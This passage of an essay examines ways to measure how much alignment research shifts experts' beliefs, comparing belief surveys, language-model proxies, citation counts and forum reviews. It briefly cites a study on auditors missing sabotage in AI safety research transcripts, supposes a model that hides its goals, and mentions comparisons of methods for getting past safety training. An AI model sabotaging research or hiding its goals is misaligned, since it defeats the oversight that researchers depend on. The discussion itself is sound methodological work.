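Smaller studies mostly found weaker correlations. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys, though the survey figure could easily be due to chance. They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, surveys did slightly better than markets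 (0.49 against 0.41).

The largest project of this kind, SCORE, had somewhat better results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the best versions of two methods for collecting human judgments were right 76% and 78% of the time. About half of the 164 papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

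People seem to find new results harder to predict than replications. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants showed little ability to predict tests of 22 new hypotheses. Replications may be easier because forecasters can see how strong the original evidence was. After the panel has read a paper, the organiser should therefore ask how likely its result is to replicate.

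### Discounting the shift

Suppose a panel member thinks a result has a probability ρ of replicating. Their credence in the target claim would be p₁ if it replicated and p₀ if it didn't. Their credence now should be

$$p = \rho\,p_1 + (1-\rho)\,p_0$$

For example, suppose someone who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true reads a paper that would move them to 80% if they knew the result would replicate, and leave them at 20% if they knew it wouldn't. With a 50% chance of replication, they should now be at 50%, and the squared shift is 0.09 instead of 0.36. If a failed replication would instead lower them to 10%, they should now be at 45%.

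The organiser shouldn't multiply everyone's shift by the chance of replication, because careful readers will already have allowed for it. It's better to ask for all four numbers and check that they are consistent. Suppose someone reports a posterior of 75%, a 60% chance of replication, and credences of 80% if the result replicates and 25% if it doesn't. Weighting the two credences by the chance of each outcome gives 58%, so either they have forgotten their own doubts about the paper or one of their other answers is wrong. The organiser can ask them to recheck their answers.

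The panel's estimate of ρ may be too high. In Gordon and colleagues' data, forecasters overestimated the replication rate by 12 to 14 points on average. If the person in the first example had put ρ at 64% and the organiser lowered that to 50%, their credence would fall from 58% to 50%. But this correction is based on data from psychology and economics, and alignment researchers may be more or less optimistic about each other's work.

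When readers are estimating a quantity, they should also discount the size of the published effect. In SCORE, the average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. A reader who fully adopted the published estimate would usually have overestimated the effect.

### Checks for an organiser

Showing each half of the panel a different paper, as suggested earlier, also lets us subtract random error from the score. Suppose people who read the emergent misalignment paper have an average squared shift of 0.05 on its target question, while people who read an unrelated paper have 0.02. The second group's answers moved without seeing the result, so we can attribute only about 0.03 to the paper. This subtraction works for squared shifts, but not absolute ones, because independent errors add the same amount to both groups' average squared shifts.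 The unrelated paper should be about as long and technical as the real one, so that both groups put in similar effort.

It makes sense to rerun the original analysis before asking anyone to replicate an experiment. SCORE researchers tried this for 143 papers and got exactly the same result for 54% of them, and for 77% of those with both data and code shared. In alignment research, rerunning the code might take a day and would catch some of the simplest mistakes, such as a bug in the scoring script.

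A second survey after a year shows whether the shift lasted. The organiser should repeat the target question and ask what has changed people's minds since the last survey. Some may have forgotten the paper, while others may have read a criticism of it or decided that newer models behave differently. The group that read the unrelated paper should answer as well, and the organiser should ask them whether they have since read the first paper, because many will have by then.

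A third survey should follow any attempt to replicate the study. If researchers replicate only the papers they already doubt, the results will make the whole field look worse than it is, so a funder should choose some papers at random. It should also pay for two tests where possible, one on the original models and one on newer models:

| Original models | Newer models | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
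| Same result | Same result | The finding holds, though people may still misinterpret it |
| Same result | Different result | The finding was right about the older models |
| Different result | Different result | The original finding was wrong |
| Different result | Same result | One of the tests was faulty or too small |

The organiser can then compare people's latest credences with the ones they gave before the first study. A shift that survives both tests is much better evidence of learning than one found by a survey in the first week. But the first test requires the original models, and companies often retire old ones, so a study that includes at least one model with downloadable weights will be much easier to check later.

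## Using language models in place of a human panel

Surveying 60 alignment researchers about one paper could take 16 weeks and almost 200 invitations. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes, as often as the organiser likes. One system measures how much an experiment's result changes a model's answers, and several studies have tested how well models predict results. But nobody seems to have checked whether the same papers change both a model's answers and alignment researchers' beliefs.

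### How AutoDiscovery scores a result

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. AI agents propose a hypothesis, such as a link between a gene and test scores in an Alzheimer's dataset, then write and run code to check it. The system chooses what to explore next by measuring how much each result changes a language model's "belief", which here means the answers it gives.

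The system first asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result. (For OpenAI's GPT-4o, n is 30.) The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. The system then adds the result to the prompt and asks another n times. If the model answers "true" k₀ times before and k₁ times after, the prior and posterior are

$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1+k_0,\; 1+n-k_0)$$

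$$\text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\; 1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

A Beta distribution uses two positive numbers to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is the first number divided by their sum, and the distribution narrows as the numbers grow. The score is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior, and it counts only if the mean crosses 50%.

Suppose GPT-4o says 9 times out of 30 that a lie detector works on most models, and 27 times out of 30 after seeing a successful test. The prior is Beta(10, 22), with a mean of 31%, and the posterior is Beta(37, 25), with a mean of 60%. The score is 7.9 bits.

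The formula gives both rounds of answers equal weight, so the posterior is only 60% even though the model answered "true" 90% of the time after being shown the result. A model that switched from 30 "false" answers to 30 "true" ones would end up at exactly 50%. The score also depends on how many times the system asks. With 300 answers per round in the same proportions, it would be about 80 bits. These bits therefore aren't comparable with those of a human panel, where a person who moved from 31% to 60% would score about a quarter of a bit.

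Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. It now uses the change in the mean, which is 28 points in this example. The model also now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because with only two options, a model that leans only moderately towards "true" may answer "true" almost every time.

They also showed why they combine the answers with a formula instead of taking the second round as the posterior. GPT-4o initially gave 96% to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When they showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its answers fell to 51%, as if it had no prior. The formula gives 74%. This is a reasonable repair, but it means that the researchers, not the model, determine how much the evidence counts, and the new version has a setting for this.

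Agarwal and colleagues recruited raters with advanced degrees in science, maths or engineering, three for each hypothesis, to see whether people found the same results surprising. About 67% of the results the score picked out also surprised the raters. When the system instead picked results by asking the model directly whether they were surprising, the figure was 11%. Models, like people, seem to be better at stating their beliefs before and after a result than at judging how surprising it was.

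The test has limits. Raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The survey asked for each belief only once, so it measured surprise and not learning. It also covered only results that had surprised the model, so it can't show how many results surprised people but not the model.

### How well models predict experiments

A language model that can't predict how experiments turn out would be a poor substitute for a panel, because its prior would contain almost no information. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave models pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which idea did better on the paper's benchmarks. Ordinary models did about as well as guessing, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look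 up older papers chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

On 45 of those pairs, this system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five human experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right on unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Newer models can do something similar without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect the scores of small machine-learning programs. Predictions from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half the variance in the outcomes (an R² of 0.49) and got the direction right 82% of the time. Its R² on individual tasks ranged from 0.39 to 0.94.

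All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But a good forecaster would also seem to underestimate these effects, because the team ran each change only once and the largest results are partly luck. Starting from the predictions is more useful. The reported figures imply that for each standard deviation Opus 5.5 predicted, the score actually moved by about 0.8 on average (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61), so by that measure its predictions were slightly too extreme.

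What a model has read can affect its predictions more than the choice of model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine projects on training and running AI models. When Claude Opus 5 could read earlier records from the same project, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, records from other projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. On one project, the weakest of 13 models predicted better with records than the strongest did without them. An organiser should therefore give the model the earlier work that a human panel would know. But choosing that work raises the same problem as choosing a panel, because it determines how much the model has left to learn.

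There is also some evidence that models can interpret results well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments on eight AI research problems and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate model wrote all the code. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, this measures how quickly the experiments led to a better score, not whether the researcher's beliefs were accurate.

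Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they stayed accurate for studies that weren't public when its training ended. Like human forecasters, it overestimated the size of the effects.

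In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict results from researchers' published plans. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the mean squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' 80% ranges also contained the result about as often as they should, whereas people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that "only modestly overturns priors", which is the question that measuring belief shifts is meant to answer.

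### Benchmark scores and claims about alignment

In nearly all of these tests, the model had to predict a number or say which of two numbers would be higher. Some alignment questions take this form. For example, a language model might predict quite well what share of 1,000 answers will be hostile after a chat model is trained on insecure code. It's harder to say how much that share should change anyone's credence that a flaw in training data will make a released model harmful. And for a claim such as "most neurons have one main job", people first have to agree on what counts as a job.

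Wen and colleagues filtered out papers on "understanding" or "rethinking" a topic, which would exclude much of the conceptual work in alignment. Alignment was one of the five topics in their comparison with experts, but at most 12 of the 45 pairs were about it, and the question was still which method scored higher. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) is the closest test to alignment research. It found that both researchers and ten leading models often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments.

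There is decent evidence that models can answer questions about machine learning results, but very little that they can do the same for alignment experiments. None of these studies compared a model's belief shift on a target question with a human panel's.

### Scoring old papers with old models

If a model's training ended before a result came out, researchers can collect its prior even years later without hindsight affecting it, which they can't do with a human panel. For example, they could still ask a model trained only on text from before the early papers on neurons the questions that nobody seems to have asked interpretability researchers at the time.

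Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, tried a simple version of this on more than two million papers. They used five models trained before the papers appeared and measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the words of a text poorly. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists picked as surprising had higher perplexity than those the panel found unsurprising. But perplexity doesn't show which claim was unexpected, or what the model would conclude if the claim were true.

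Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date, though easier, doesn't work. They gave nine models forecasting questions from before and after each model's training ended. Telling the models to use only what they could have known before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Fischhoff's students had the same difficulty when he told them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

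The organiser therefore needs a model that really is old, and such models are usually weak. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained only on text up to a fixed year, and acknowledges that this restriction limits their performance. When Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1, it was only 53.7% accurate. They suspect it reasoned less well and knew less about recent AI research. If a model like this changes its answers a lot after reading a paper, the change may reflect the model's weakness more than what the field believed.

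The dates can also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that a model's stated and actual cutoff dates often differ, and that one model trained on historical text showed knowledge of later facts. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trains a separate model for each year, checks whether text from later years becomes steadily harder for a model to predict, as it should if the model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. Vivalt also asked models whether they recalled any results. They said they did for some papers whose findings had been public earlier, which Vivalt had already excluded. For an alignment result, the organiser should use the date of the first public mention, which may be a forum post, instead of the paper's date.

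A funder could make this easier for future papers by saving a strong model with downloadable weights every few months. If a paper turns out to matter, the funder can question a model saved just before the paper appeared.

### Whose belief does the model report?

The wording of a question can change a model's answer. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model's choice changed. Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, which typically changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. A change of that size is fairly small but could reorder papers with similar scores. An organiser could write each question in ten ways and treat the spread of answers as part of the margin of error.

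Models also don't reliably follow Bayes' rule, under which nobody can predict the direction of the next change in belief. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) found that they could often predict from a model's first answer which way it would change. The models tended to move further towards the side they already favoured, including when they judged whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o did the opposite with the facts about health and lifespan. Perhaps models stick to a first answer when they reason on from it, but ignore their priors when someone asks afresh with new evidence. A model can answer questions about thousands of papers, so it would be cheap to run Augenblick and Rabin's test on it and find out which error is more common.

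Even a perfectly rational model could have a different prior from the experts it replaces. If experts can only guess which of two methods works, and a model already predicts the right answer, the experts will learn more from the paper than the model will. The better a model becomes at predicting results, the more it will undervalue papers that corrected the field's mistakes. It can also overvalue papers, because it lacks information about failed experiments that researchers mention to each other but never publish.

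Thirty answers from one model also can't stand in for the views of 30 people, and using several models may not help much. The five models in Zhang and Evans ranked papers in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93. Alignment researchers disagree much more about which experiments matter, and a panel of models could easily miss this disagreement. One possible solution is to ask the model to predict how each camp of researchers will answer, instead of asking it what is true.

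Using a model to judge research about models also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a paper reports that a company's model hides its goals, and an organiser uses that same model to score the paper. In training the model, the company may have shaped how it answers questions about its own safety, even by accident. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas, but those ideas were about tasks like classifying leaves and predicting taxi fares. It would be safer to use models from several companies, leave out any that the paper studies, and check whether the scores depend on which company made the model.

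### Testing a model against a human panel

Testing whether a model can replace a panel requires having both score the same papers. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of one study from 119 experts and two models. The forecasts' correlation with the actual effects was 0.87 for the experts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. But the researchers didn't test whether the result changed the experts' and the models' beliefs by similar amounts.

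The foundation with forty alignment papers could do this for the priors and the belief shifts. For each paper, 20 researchers would answer questions based on summaries. The model would answer the same questions from the same summaries, without internet access, and a third party would store its answers before anyone saw the panel's. The foundation would need to choose papers that came out after the model's training ended, and include some with null results.

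The model shouldn't have to agree with the panel more closely than researchers agree with each other. To measure how closely researchers agree, the foundation can split each paper's 20 researchers at random into two groups of ten and calculate each group's average shift. If the two groups' averages correlate at 0.6 across the forty papers, and the model's scores also correlate at 0.6 with each group's averages, the model is about as useful as another ten researchers. Forty papers would give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true one from about 0.35 to 0.77.

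The biology trial could serve as a small pilot, because the panel's answers already exist. According to Vivalt, the training data of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ends in December 2025, before the trial's paper came out. An organiser could ask the model to predict the two success rates, then ask it about outbreak risk before and after showing it the results. If the model's risk estimate fell by 90%, while the panel's median fell by a third, that would be an early warning against using it for target questions, even if it had predicted the trial well.

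## Comparison with citation counts

A funder who doesn't want to pay for surveys could count how many later papers cite each study. A citation shows that a later paper mentions the study, but not what the citing researchers believed beforehand, whether the study changed their minds, or even whether they read it. Still, researchers usually cite the work they built on, so a study that taught many people something should collect many citations.

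Citation counts have practical advantages over any survey. They are free and public, and they cover nearly every published paper, including old ones whose readers never recorded their prior beliefs. Nobody has to choose a panel or write a question. One person can't easily fake them, because each citation comes from a separate paper. They also reflect what researchers did in their own work, which may be better evidence than what they tell a survey. Many citations are careless or merely polite, but *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) describes a common reply that these imperfections may average out over a large enough number of papers, though this doesn't help anyone judge a single article.

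### How much cited papers influence their readers

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked researchers with papers from 2015 about two works that each had cited. The 9,380 respondents rated how much 17,154 references had influenced their research choices. They gave 54% of the references one of the two lowest ratings, for at most a minor influence, such as an extra sentence in the discussion. So more than half of the citations in the sample reflected very little learning.

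However, references to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect a major influence. The chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. If these figures are taken at face value, a paper with 1,000 citations was a major influence on about 156 later papers, roughly 2,500 times the figure for a paper with one citation. Raw counts therefore seem to rank papers in the right order but understate the gap between the top and the bottom.

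Part of that gap may come from fame. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random subset of respondents a reference's citation count before they rated its quality. Seeing the count lowered ratings of papers in the bottom half for citations and made no substantial difference in the top half. People apparently think less of a paper because few others have cited it, even when they have cited it themselves.

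The survey also asked about research choices, which aren't the same as beliefs. An author who uses somebody's dataset may truthfully report a major influence without having changed their mind about anything. Conversely, if a study convinces researchers that lie detectors for language models will never work, they will stop writing the papers about lie detectors that would have cited it. Citation counts are likely to miss this kind of learning, which saves a field a lot of wasted work.

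### Papers that failed to replicate

A paper can also collect citations for a result that is wrong. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers whose experiments were repeated in three replication projects, on psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, these had on average 153 more citations each than the papers that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, which is large even for *Nature* and *Science*, whose papers typically received around 40 a year.

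Experts had also traded in prediction markets on whether each result would replicate. The papers they doubted had more citations than those they trusted. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting results.

Interest in a doubtful result can be reasonable. Suppose a surprising paper would raise a reader's credence in a claim from 10% to 80% if the result were sure to replicate, but the reader gives it only a 40% chance of replicating. The reader should move to 38%, a shift of 28 points. A safer paper with an 80% chance of replicating might move the reader from 70% to 86% on another claim, a shift of 16 points. The reader learns more from the surprising paper, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

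The way papers were cited after their replications failed is harder to defend. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure. A reader who learns of a failed replication should often lose most of the confidence they got from the original paper. A second belief survey would detect that loss of confidence even as the citation count kept rising.

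Other studies disagree about whether citations track replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimate that the failure reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the effect grew over time. They can't rule out other causes, such as new criticism of the same line of research. They also describe two earlier studies of psychology papers in which successful replications were associated with slightly more citations and failed ones with slightly fewer, though neither effect was statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations in psychology don't predict replication.

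In systems biology, which builds mathematical models of living things, the relationship seems to be reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models received about 30% more citations than the others. One likely reason is that other researchers can only build on a model that works.

So it isn't clear that false findings attract more citations in general. Studies agree more consistently about the effect of a failed replication. Even the largest study found that a paper loses only a modest share of its citations after one.

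### Citations and expert judgment

Thelwall and colleagues compared citations with expert judgments on a much larger scale, using grades from the UK's Research Excellence Framework. In this exercise, more than 1,000 experts grade research for originality, significance and rigour. Across 87,739 journal articles, the correlation between grades and citations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the field, after adjusting for each field's usual citation rate. No field had a citation threshold above which every article was excellent.

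Even a correlation of 0.5 means that citations account for only a quarter of the variation in grades. The grades were imperfect, because each expert had about 370 pieces of work to score in a year. In some subjects, experts who disagreed could look at citation data, which may have raised the correlation a little. Correlations tend to be higher for groups of papers than for single papers. For example, an older study of whole psychology departments found a correlation of 0.9. Citations may therefore be more useful for comparing two large research programmes than for comparing two papers.

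Citation counts also seem better at separating noticed papers from ignored ones than at separating good papers from excellent ones. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a website where biomedical researchers recommend articles. Articles with at least three recommendations had far more citations than articles with none from the same journal issues. But among articles with exactly one recommendation, the expert's rating of "good", "very good" or "exceptional" was at best moderately related to citations. The first comparison somewhat overstates how well citations track quality, because it leaves out articles with one or two recommendations, and a recommendation may itself bring an article more readers.

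The evidence is mixed in machine learning, which is closer to alignment research. In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared the 2014 review scores with citations. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

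The figure for accepted papers is low partly because papers needed high scores to get in, so their scores varied little, which makes any correlation smaller. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers are easier both to review and to cite, in which case citation counts partly measure good writing.

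Authors may predict citations better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to another conference, ICML 2023. The papers they ranked first later received twice as many citations as those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, sorting by the authors' rankings gave a gap of 13.5 citations, while sorting by the reviewers' final scores gave a gap of 7.9.

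But one paper with 979 citations explains much of that difference. Its authors ranked it first, while the reviewers scored it lower than the authors' other submissions. Since the comparison covered only 280 authors, this paper added at least 3.5 citations to the authors' gap and took as much from the reviewers' gap. Without it, the reviewers would have done about as well as the authors. The authors still did much better on rejected papers, with a gap of 6.1 citations compared with 0.8 for reviewers. Because one highly cited paper can change an average this much, any study of citations should use ranks or logarithms instead.

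The source of the counts matters too. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared review scores from the ICLR 2025 conference with citation counts. The correlation was only 0.19 in an earlier version of the analysis, which used counts from one source in March 2026, but much stronger with counts from a different source in August 2026.

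These correlations don't show whether the experts or the citations were right when they disagreed. *Science of science* (2022) calls this the fundamental problem of research evaluation, because nobody can observe a paper's quality directly. A low correlation could mean that citations are a poor measure, that experts are poor judges, or that the two reflect different things.

### Citations in alignment research

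Citation databases miss a lot of alignment research. Many researchers publish on forums, and AI companies report results in blog posts and in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. Turner's team first described the maze study in forum posts, and Cammarata argued for studying neurons in an essay. Other papers can cite these, but databases don't index them consistently. Databases can miss conference papers too. The analysis of ICLR 2025 had to leave out 28 of 163 papers because they lacked a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, although at least 26 of them had citations.

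Citation counts also favor papers that provide a tool over papers that answer a question. Suppose one team releases a dataset of 10,000 lies told by language models, and another shows that lie detectors stop working on larger models. Everyone who uses the dataset will cite the first paper, whether or not it taught them anything. The dataset may well be more valuable to the field, but a citation count can't show which paper changed people's beliefs.

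Citation counts also depend on the size of a paper's audience. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Anyone who builds a chatbot might cite a paper that improves the method. A paper about whether models hide their goals has a much smaller audience, even if it matters more for safety.

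In a small field, a few groups can also produce most of a paper's citations. If four groups each publish five papers a year and always cite each other, each paper will get 15 citations a year from the other three groups. By comparison, half of the ICML submissions that Su and colleagues followed had about four citations or fewer after 16 months. The groups needn't be dishonest, since they may be the only people working on the problem.

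There is little direct data on who cites alignment papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of links stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. These links mostly reflect who works with whom, so they are only indirect evidence about citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) charts citations by safety topic, but it puts some fairly well-cited papers on sycophancy (models being overly agreeable) under alignment and others under different headings. This shows how hard it is to define the field, which an analyst has to do before comparing a paper with the field's average.

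An alignment result can be well cited without having survived checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that looked for independent verification in a set of alignment papers and found none.

Alex Turner has complained that two early papers on *activation steering*, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, get too little credit. One describes the maze work by Turner's team, and the other is on GPT-2, an early language model. Turner asked people to cite both after Anthropic's 2024 demonstration "Golden Gate Claude" used a similar technique to make the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

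Turner co-wrote both papers, so this isn't a neutral view. But it's plausible, because people who learn a technique from a later, more famous example may cite only that. In January 2023, Turner recorded a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly change what language models value. This shows that Turner took the idea seriously early on, but finding out how many other people learned it from the two papers would have required asking them.

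### Forum votes and yearly reviews

Forum votes cover some of the work that citation databases miss. Members of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, vote posts up or down, and votes from members with higher standing count for more. Most votes arrive within days. But people vote for many reasons, such as liking the writing or agreeing with the conclusion, and many voters don't work on alignment. A post that tells readers what they already believe may score very well.

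LessWrong also holds a review each December of posts from the previous calendar year. Members nominate posts, write reviews of them and vote on which were most valuable. A strong vote uses a disproportionate share of a member's voting budget, which encourages members to save strong votes for the posts they care about most. The posts are one to two years old by the time of the vote, so voters have had time to see whether an idea was useful or an experiment held up.

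The review is probably the closest thing alignment has to a regular judgment of past work, but hindsight bias can make a post that changed people's minds look obvious two years later. The organisers could reduce this bias by showing voters any forecasts people recorded before the post came out.

### The measures side by side

| | Belief shift | Citations | LessWrong's yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
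| Cost | About seven hours of researchers' time per paper, with 20 people | Free | Members' unpaid time |
| Delay | Days, with a second check after a month | Usually a year or more | One to two years |
| Coverage | Only studies that somebody chose in advance | Nearly all formal papers, few forum posts | Posts that members nominate |
| Easiest way to game it | Choose a friendly or uninformed panel, or report a false prior | Groups cite each other | Ask friends to vote |
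| What raises the score | Unexpected results that the panel thinks are relevant to the target question | Useful tools, clear writing, fame and a busy topic | Ideas that members remember and found useful |

Citation counts take a long time to become informative, partly because most papers get so few citations. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles have five or fewer after three years. If one paper has three citations and another has six, the difference could easily be luck. Belief shift can be measured much sooner, but only if someone thought to survey people before they saw the results, and nobody will have done that for some of the most important papers.

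### A head-to-head test

None of the studies described here measured belief shifts and citations for the same papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy came closest by comparing citations with prediction market prices, but those prices reflected how much experts trusted each result after publication, not how much it had changed their minds. A proper comparison needs surveys of beliefs before and after many results, and Evans and colleagues found that social scientists almost never run both.

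It also needs a third measure. If belief shifts and citations turned out to be unrelated, that alone wouldn't show which one to trust. A funder of alignment research could run the test like this:

1. Over two years, choose 120 experiments at random before their results exist, including some whose authors plan to publish only on a forum or a company website. Assign each one a target question from a shared list of about ten.
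2. Recruit 120 alignment researchers and give each of them 12 experiments at random, so that every experiment has 12 readers. They answer the target question before and immediately after seeing the result. The experiment's score is the average squared shift.
3. Three years after each result comes out, count its citations in two databases and record any forum votes.
4. Rerun the original code for every experiment where possible, and fully replicate 30 of them, chosen at random.
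5. Recruit 60 different researchers and show each of them 40 random pairs of experiments, along with what the reruns and replications found. For each pair, they say which experiment gave the field better reason to change its beliefs or plans.

The last step produces 2,400 comparisons, or 40 for each experiment, which is enough to rank them. The organiser should hide citation counts from the new panel, because Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment suggests that seeing a low count would influence its judgment. The question is then how well each measure's ranking matches the new panel's. The funder should write down in advance what each outcome would mean:

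| Correlation of belief shift with the new ranking | Correlation of citations with the new ranking | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | About 0.2 | Belief shift is the better measure |
| About 0.2 | About 0.5 | Citations are better, and the surveys aren't worth their cost |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Depends on how closely the two measures agree |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Neither is much use for judging single experiments |

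In the third case, if belief shift and citations correlate at 0.7, combining them would raise the correlation with the new ranking only from 0.5 to 0.54. The funder could then use surveys when it needs an early answer and citations when it can wait. If the two measures correlate at only 0.2, combining them would raise the correlation with the ranking to about 0.65, and collecting both would make sense.

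The foundation's forty papers wouldn't be enough for this test. If the true correlations are 0.5 and 0.2, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, forty experiments give only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference, while 120 give about 85%. Correlations much above 0.5 seem unlikely. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, part of the SCORE project, found a median correlation of only 0.08, and a maximum of 0.55, between whether a result held up and other possible signs of credibility.

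Noise in the surveys could make belief shift look worse than it is. The organiser can check for this by comparing random halves of each experiment's panel, as in the test of language models. If the two halves' scores correlate at 0.4, the combined score of all 12 readers can't be expected to correlate above about 0.76 with anything else.

The new panel could also be biased, in either direction. Its members know how things turned out, so they may underrate results that were surprising at the time, which would bias the comparison against belief shift. But they are also alignment researchers answering a question about beliefs, much like the first panel, which would bias it towards belief shift. The 30 replications provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers. If the experiments that fail to replicate have more citations but smaller belief shifts than those that succeed,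 that would be evidence for belief shift. With only 30 replications, though, the difference would have to be large to be convincing.

Each member of the first panel would spend four hours on the surveys over two years, at 20 minutes per experiment. Each member of the second panel would spend about two hours, at three minutes per pair. That comes to 600 hours, or $60,000 at $100 an hour, plus the cost of the reruns and replications. The full answer would take about five years, but the funder could compare belief shifts with forum votes as soon as the first results came out.

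## Using belief change to decide what to fund

A funder choosing among grant applications has no results to show a panel yet, so it has to estimate how far each study would shift beliefs. The conditional trees method gives this estimate for yes-or-no questions, and Mikhaeil and Green estimate it for quantities.

### Expected learning

The funder uses the consensus prior to calculate how likely each possible result is. For each result, it then calculates the posterior and its Wasserstein-2 distance from the prior. The study's *expected learning* is the average of these distances, weighted by the probability of each result.

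The average squared distance is easier to calculate. If the prior is a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and the study has a standard error of s, it is

$$E\left[W_2^2\right] = \frac{v^4}{v^2+s^2} + v^2\left(1-\frac{s}{\sqrt{v^2+s^2}}\right)^2$$

The first part measures how far the field's best guess moves, and the second how much certainty the field gains. If v and s are both 1, the two parts are 0.50 and 0.09, which add up to 0.59. The expected distance is at most the square root of that total, or 0.77. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, which raises the total to 1.11 and the limit on the expected distance to 1.05. An infinitely large study would raise the total to 2.

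Four times the sample therefore gives less than twice the score. With the same number of participants, a funder could run four small studies on four equally uncertain questions, for a total score of 2.34. But each new study has its own fixed costs. Righetti's essay for METR reports that most of the costs of a trial like the biology one are fixed, and that adding another AI model is easy once the participants are there. When fixed costs are that high, one large study may be better value.

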